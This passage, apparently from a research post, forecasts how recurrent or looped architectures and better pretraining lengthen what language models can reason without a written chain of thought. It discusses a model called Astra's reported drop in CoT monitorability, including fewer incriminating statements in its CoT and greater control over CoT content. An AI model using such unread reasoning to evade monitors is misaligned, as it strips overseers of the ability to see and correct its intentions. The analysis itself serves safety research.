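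Adding the numbers 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler also raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 points, and adding 1,000 numbers did no better. According to the theory, these extra positions let a model do more computation in parallel but don't add depth. So at least part of Astra's limitation on these problems was probably too little parallel computation rather than too few layers.

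### What doubling the depth would add

A developer can double a looped model's depth by doubling its loops. Suppose this had the same effect on the horizon as doubling the layers in the 35-model data. If a 1.3-fold increase in layers goes with one doubling of the horizon, a twofold increase goes with ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.64 doublings, or a factor of 6.2. GPT-5.5's horizon would then rise from 3 minutes to about 19.

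That is also the estimate for Astra, which OpenAI reportedly built with some recurrence, but the match is probably a coincidence. The factor is sensitive to rounding, since using 1.25 instead of 1.3 would give 8.6 and using 1.35 would give 5.0. Astra also differs from GPT-5.5 in much more than depth.

A more serious problem is that deeper models usually have far more parameters, whereas loops add none. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth grows roughly as the fourth root of active parameters, so a model twice as deep typically has about 16 times as many. By the *Think Fast* figure for parameters, a 16-fold increase alone goes with a factor of 3.8. Dividing the factor of 6.2 by 3.8 leaves only about 1.6 for depth. This calculation is crude, because it divides one confounded correlation by another, but it shows how much of the 6.2 could come from size.

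Shared weights lower the estimate further. In Schwethelm and colleagues' formula, running a block twice is equivalent to giving it about 1.4 times as many parameters, which would lengthen the horizon by less than a fifth. But the formula predicts loss, and looping seems to improve reasoning more than it improves loss, so this estimate is probably too low.

| What doubling the depth with loops is worth | Factor | Horizon, starting from 3 minutes |
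|---|---|---|
| The same as doubling the layers in the 35-model data | 6.2 | 19 minutes |
| Twice as many dependent steps, each taking a person equally long | 2 | 6 minutes |
| The layer effect, less what parameters could explain | 1.6 | 5 minutes |
| 1.4 times the parameters | 1.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Nothing, because the state has already settled | 1 | 3 minutes |

The last row describes Huginn beyond about 32 loops. Training could also keep a model from benefiting from more loops. Most looped language models gain little or nothing from loops beyond those they trained with, and models rarely learn long hidden procedures from training on final answers alone. For a model retrained with twice the loops, a factor between 1.2 and 2 seems the most likely. A model can still improve much more on a single task, as Xu and Sato's small model did on permutations.

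### Perplexity and the ability to reason unread

If loops explain only part of Astra's jump, better pretraining could explain much of the rest. In December 2026, draganover argued in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that the perplexity of a base model (one that has been pretrained but not trained further) correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without CoT, and that architecture can add to the effect. The link is plausible partly because predicting the next token well often requires working out something the text leaves unsaid, and during pretraining the model has to do this without writing anything first.

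OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). The study used two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without CoT, and CoT controllability, which is how well it can follow instructions about what its CoT should look like. Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without CoT. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

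The finding on architecture means recurrence can't be dismissed as a cause. But OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, not recurrence. Both could be true if recurrence helps in general but Astra uses little of it.

OpenAI has also published its perplexity measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. They then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model is better still. The timing fits the perplexity account of Astra's jump and suggests that the next models will be able to do more without CoT, whether or not they loop more.

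OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and it acknowledges measuring perplexity on only a small amount of held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The flat stretch also poses a problem for the perplexity account, because if the no-CoT horizon of OpenAI's models kept doubling about once a year during that time, something other than perplexity was lengthening it.

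Perplexity can also fail to reflect gains in reasoning. In Huang and colleagues' looped model, extra loops on the prompt barely changed perplexity but greatly improved performance on mathematics problems. A developer could therefore add loops and lengthen the no-CoT horizon considerably with little change in perplexity.

A forecast only requires that perplexity and no-CoT ability stay correlated, but a developer deciding whether to avoid loops needs to know what each one causes. draganover asks all leading developers to publish the relationship between their models' perplexities and no-CoT horizons, which would help with the forecast but wouldn't separate the causes.

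### What happened to Astra's monitorability

A longer no-CoT horizon matters for safety only if it reduces what a monitor can see. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its CoT and better able to control what the CoT contained. When CoTs were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about the CoT only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%.

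Part of the decline may come from Astra writing less. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor. A model that solves more in a single pass needs fewer written steps, so its CoT contains less evidence even if the model has no tendency to conceal anything.

The rise in controllability was more surprising. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented low controllability as a reassuring limitation. Across 13 models, controllability rose with size but fell with further training after pretraining. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning could raise it, so a forecast that extrapolated the March results would have been wrong about the direction.

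OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. When it gave Astra mathematical side tasks that required written working, a monitor that read both the CoT and the actions detected the side tasks every time. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that a model can do without CoT. If this is right, the no-CoT horizon almost directly measures what CoT monitoring misses.

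The inference is weaker than it looks. The horizon could understate the problem, because a harmful task may require a lot of written reasoning of which only a small part is recognisably harmful. It could also overstate the problem, because a model whose reasoning is unread still has to act, and monitors can read its actions. AISI did not complete its tests of Astra on long, multi-step tasks, where this would matter most. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which draws on AISI's testing of several developers' models, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

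Monitorability need not fall as fast as the no-CoT horizon rises, though, because developers can also train models to write more informative CoTs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded CoTs that carried information about the model's own output, without using a monitor in training. This improved monitorability in three models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. Such training affects a model's propensity to reason in text but doesn't restore the necessity, which shrinks as the horizon grows.

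### Which theorems matter for a forecast

If a model runs a fixed number of loops and its hidden state can't pass from token to token outside the ordinary cache, the chain of dependent steps between two written tokens has a fixed length that training can't extend. This is the simplest theoretical result and the most useful one for forecasting. For work that can't be parallelized, doubling the loops at most doubles the number of steps, which is why the table above includes a factor of 2.

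The theorem doesn't convert that length into minutes of human work, and Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions suggest that the limit could be very high. Their transformer needs only two more layers for a graph twice the size. In the *Think Fast* data, a doubling of the horizon goes with 30% more layers, or 18 on a 60-layer model. Graph size and human time aren't the same unit, but the gap between 2 layers and 18 makes it likely that current models use their depth inefficiently. If so, better training could lengthen the no-CoT horizon considerably without adding layers.

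Most of the other theorems are of little use for forecasting the next few years. Saunshi and colleagues' proof that loops can reproduce written steps doesn't show that training will produce loops that do so. The classes TC^k describe models whose number of loops grows with the size of the problem, whereas language models run a few loops, or a few dozen, on every problem. For the same reason, the TC^1 limit on contracting loops doesn't constrain these models yet. A proof that TC^0 differs from NC^1 wouldn't change any of the figures here either, because it wouldn't show at what length a real model fails.

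### Where the forecasts part ways

Hidden reasoning may stay shallow, partly because the best latent methods learn from written solutions. In the looped language models tested so far, performance levels off at a few dozen loops or fewer. Loops also use extra computation on every token, easy or hard, while text lets a model use more only where it needs to. Writing also lets a model try many approaches and learn from the ones that work. On this view, models will keep doing new or long work in text, and their hidden reasoning will improve slowly, handling tasks that take a person a few hours by 2029.

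People who expect fast growth can point to Astra, which covered years of the earlier trend in one step, and to OpenAI's falling perplexity. They can also point to Li and colleagues' InfiLoop, which has only seven million parameters and scored 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2 with two attempts per puzzle. GPT-5.5 scored 1% without CoT, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. If the no-CoT horizon started at 19 minutes and grew at METR's rate, it would double ten times in three years and reach about 320 hours, or eight working weeks.

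That last figure requires unread reasoning to keep growing more than three times as fast as *Think Fast* measured. The evidence on loops over depth doesn't support this. Recurrence from token to token could produce such growth, because the hidden chain would then lengthen with every token the model writes. The most important disagreement is therefore probably about whether developers will adopt such designs, and this is more a question about their choices than about mathematics. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but developers don't have to follow this advice.

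A second disagreement is whether a developer can increase the number of loops in a finished model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Greenblatt's point that OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth would still be true if the model had a "dial" currently set low. The published curves suggest that turning up such a dial helps little by itself, since Parcae's performance levels off and Ouro's gets worse. But Greenblatt also asks about combining this with a small amount of fine-tuning, and there is far less evidence on that.

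The two sides also disagree about whether skills learned in text move into the hidden state as models improve. LOTUS shows that this can happen for school mathematics with about six steps. If the same happens for procedures with hundreds of steps, the no-CoT horizon could follow the horizon for written reasoning with a delay, instead of falling further behind.

OpenAI could resolve some of this uncertainty with models it already has. It could run the *Think Fast* tasks on versions of one model trained with different numbers of loops to see how much depth adds. It could also test non-looped models with different perplexities on the same tasks to see how much of Astra's jump better pretraining can explain.
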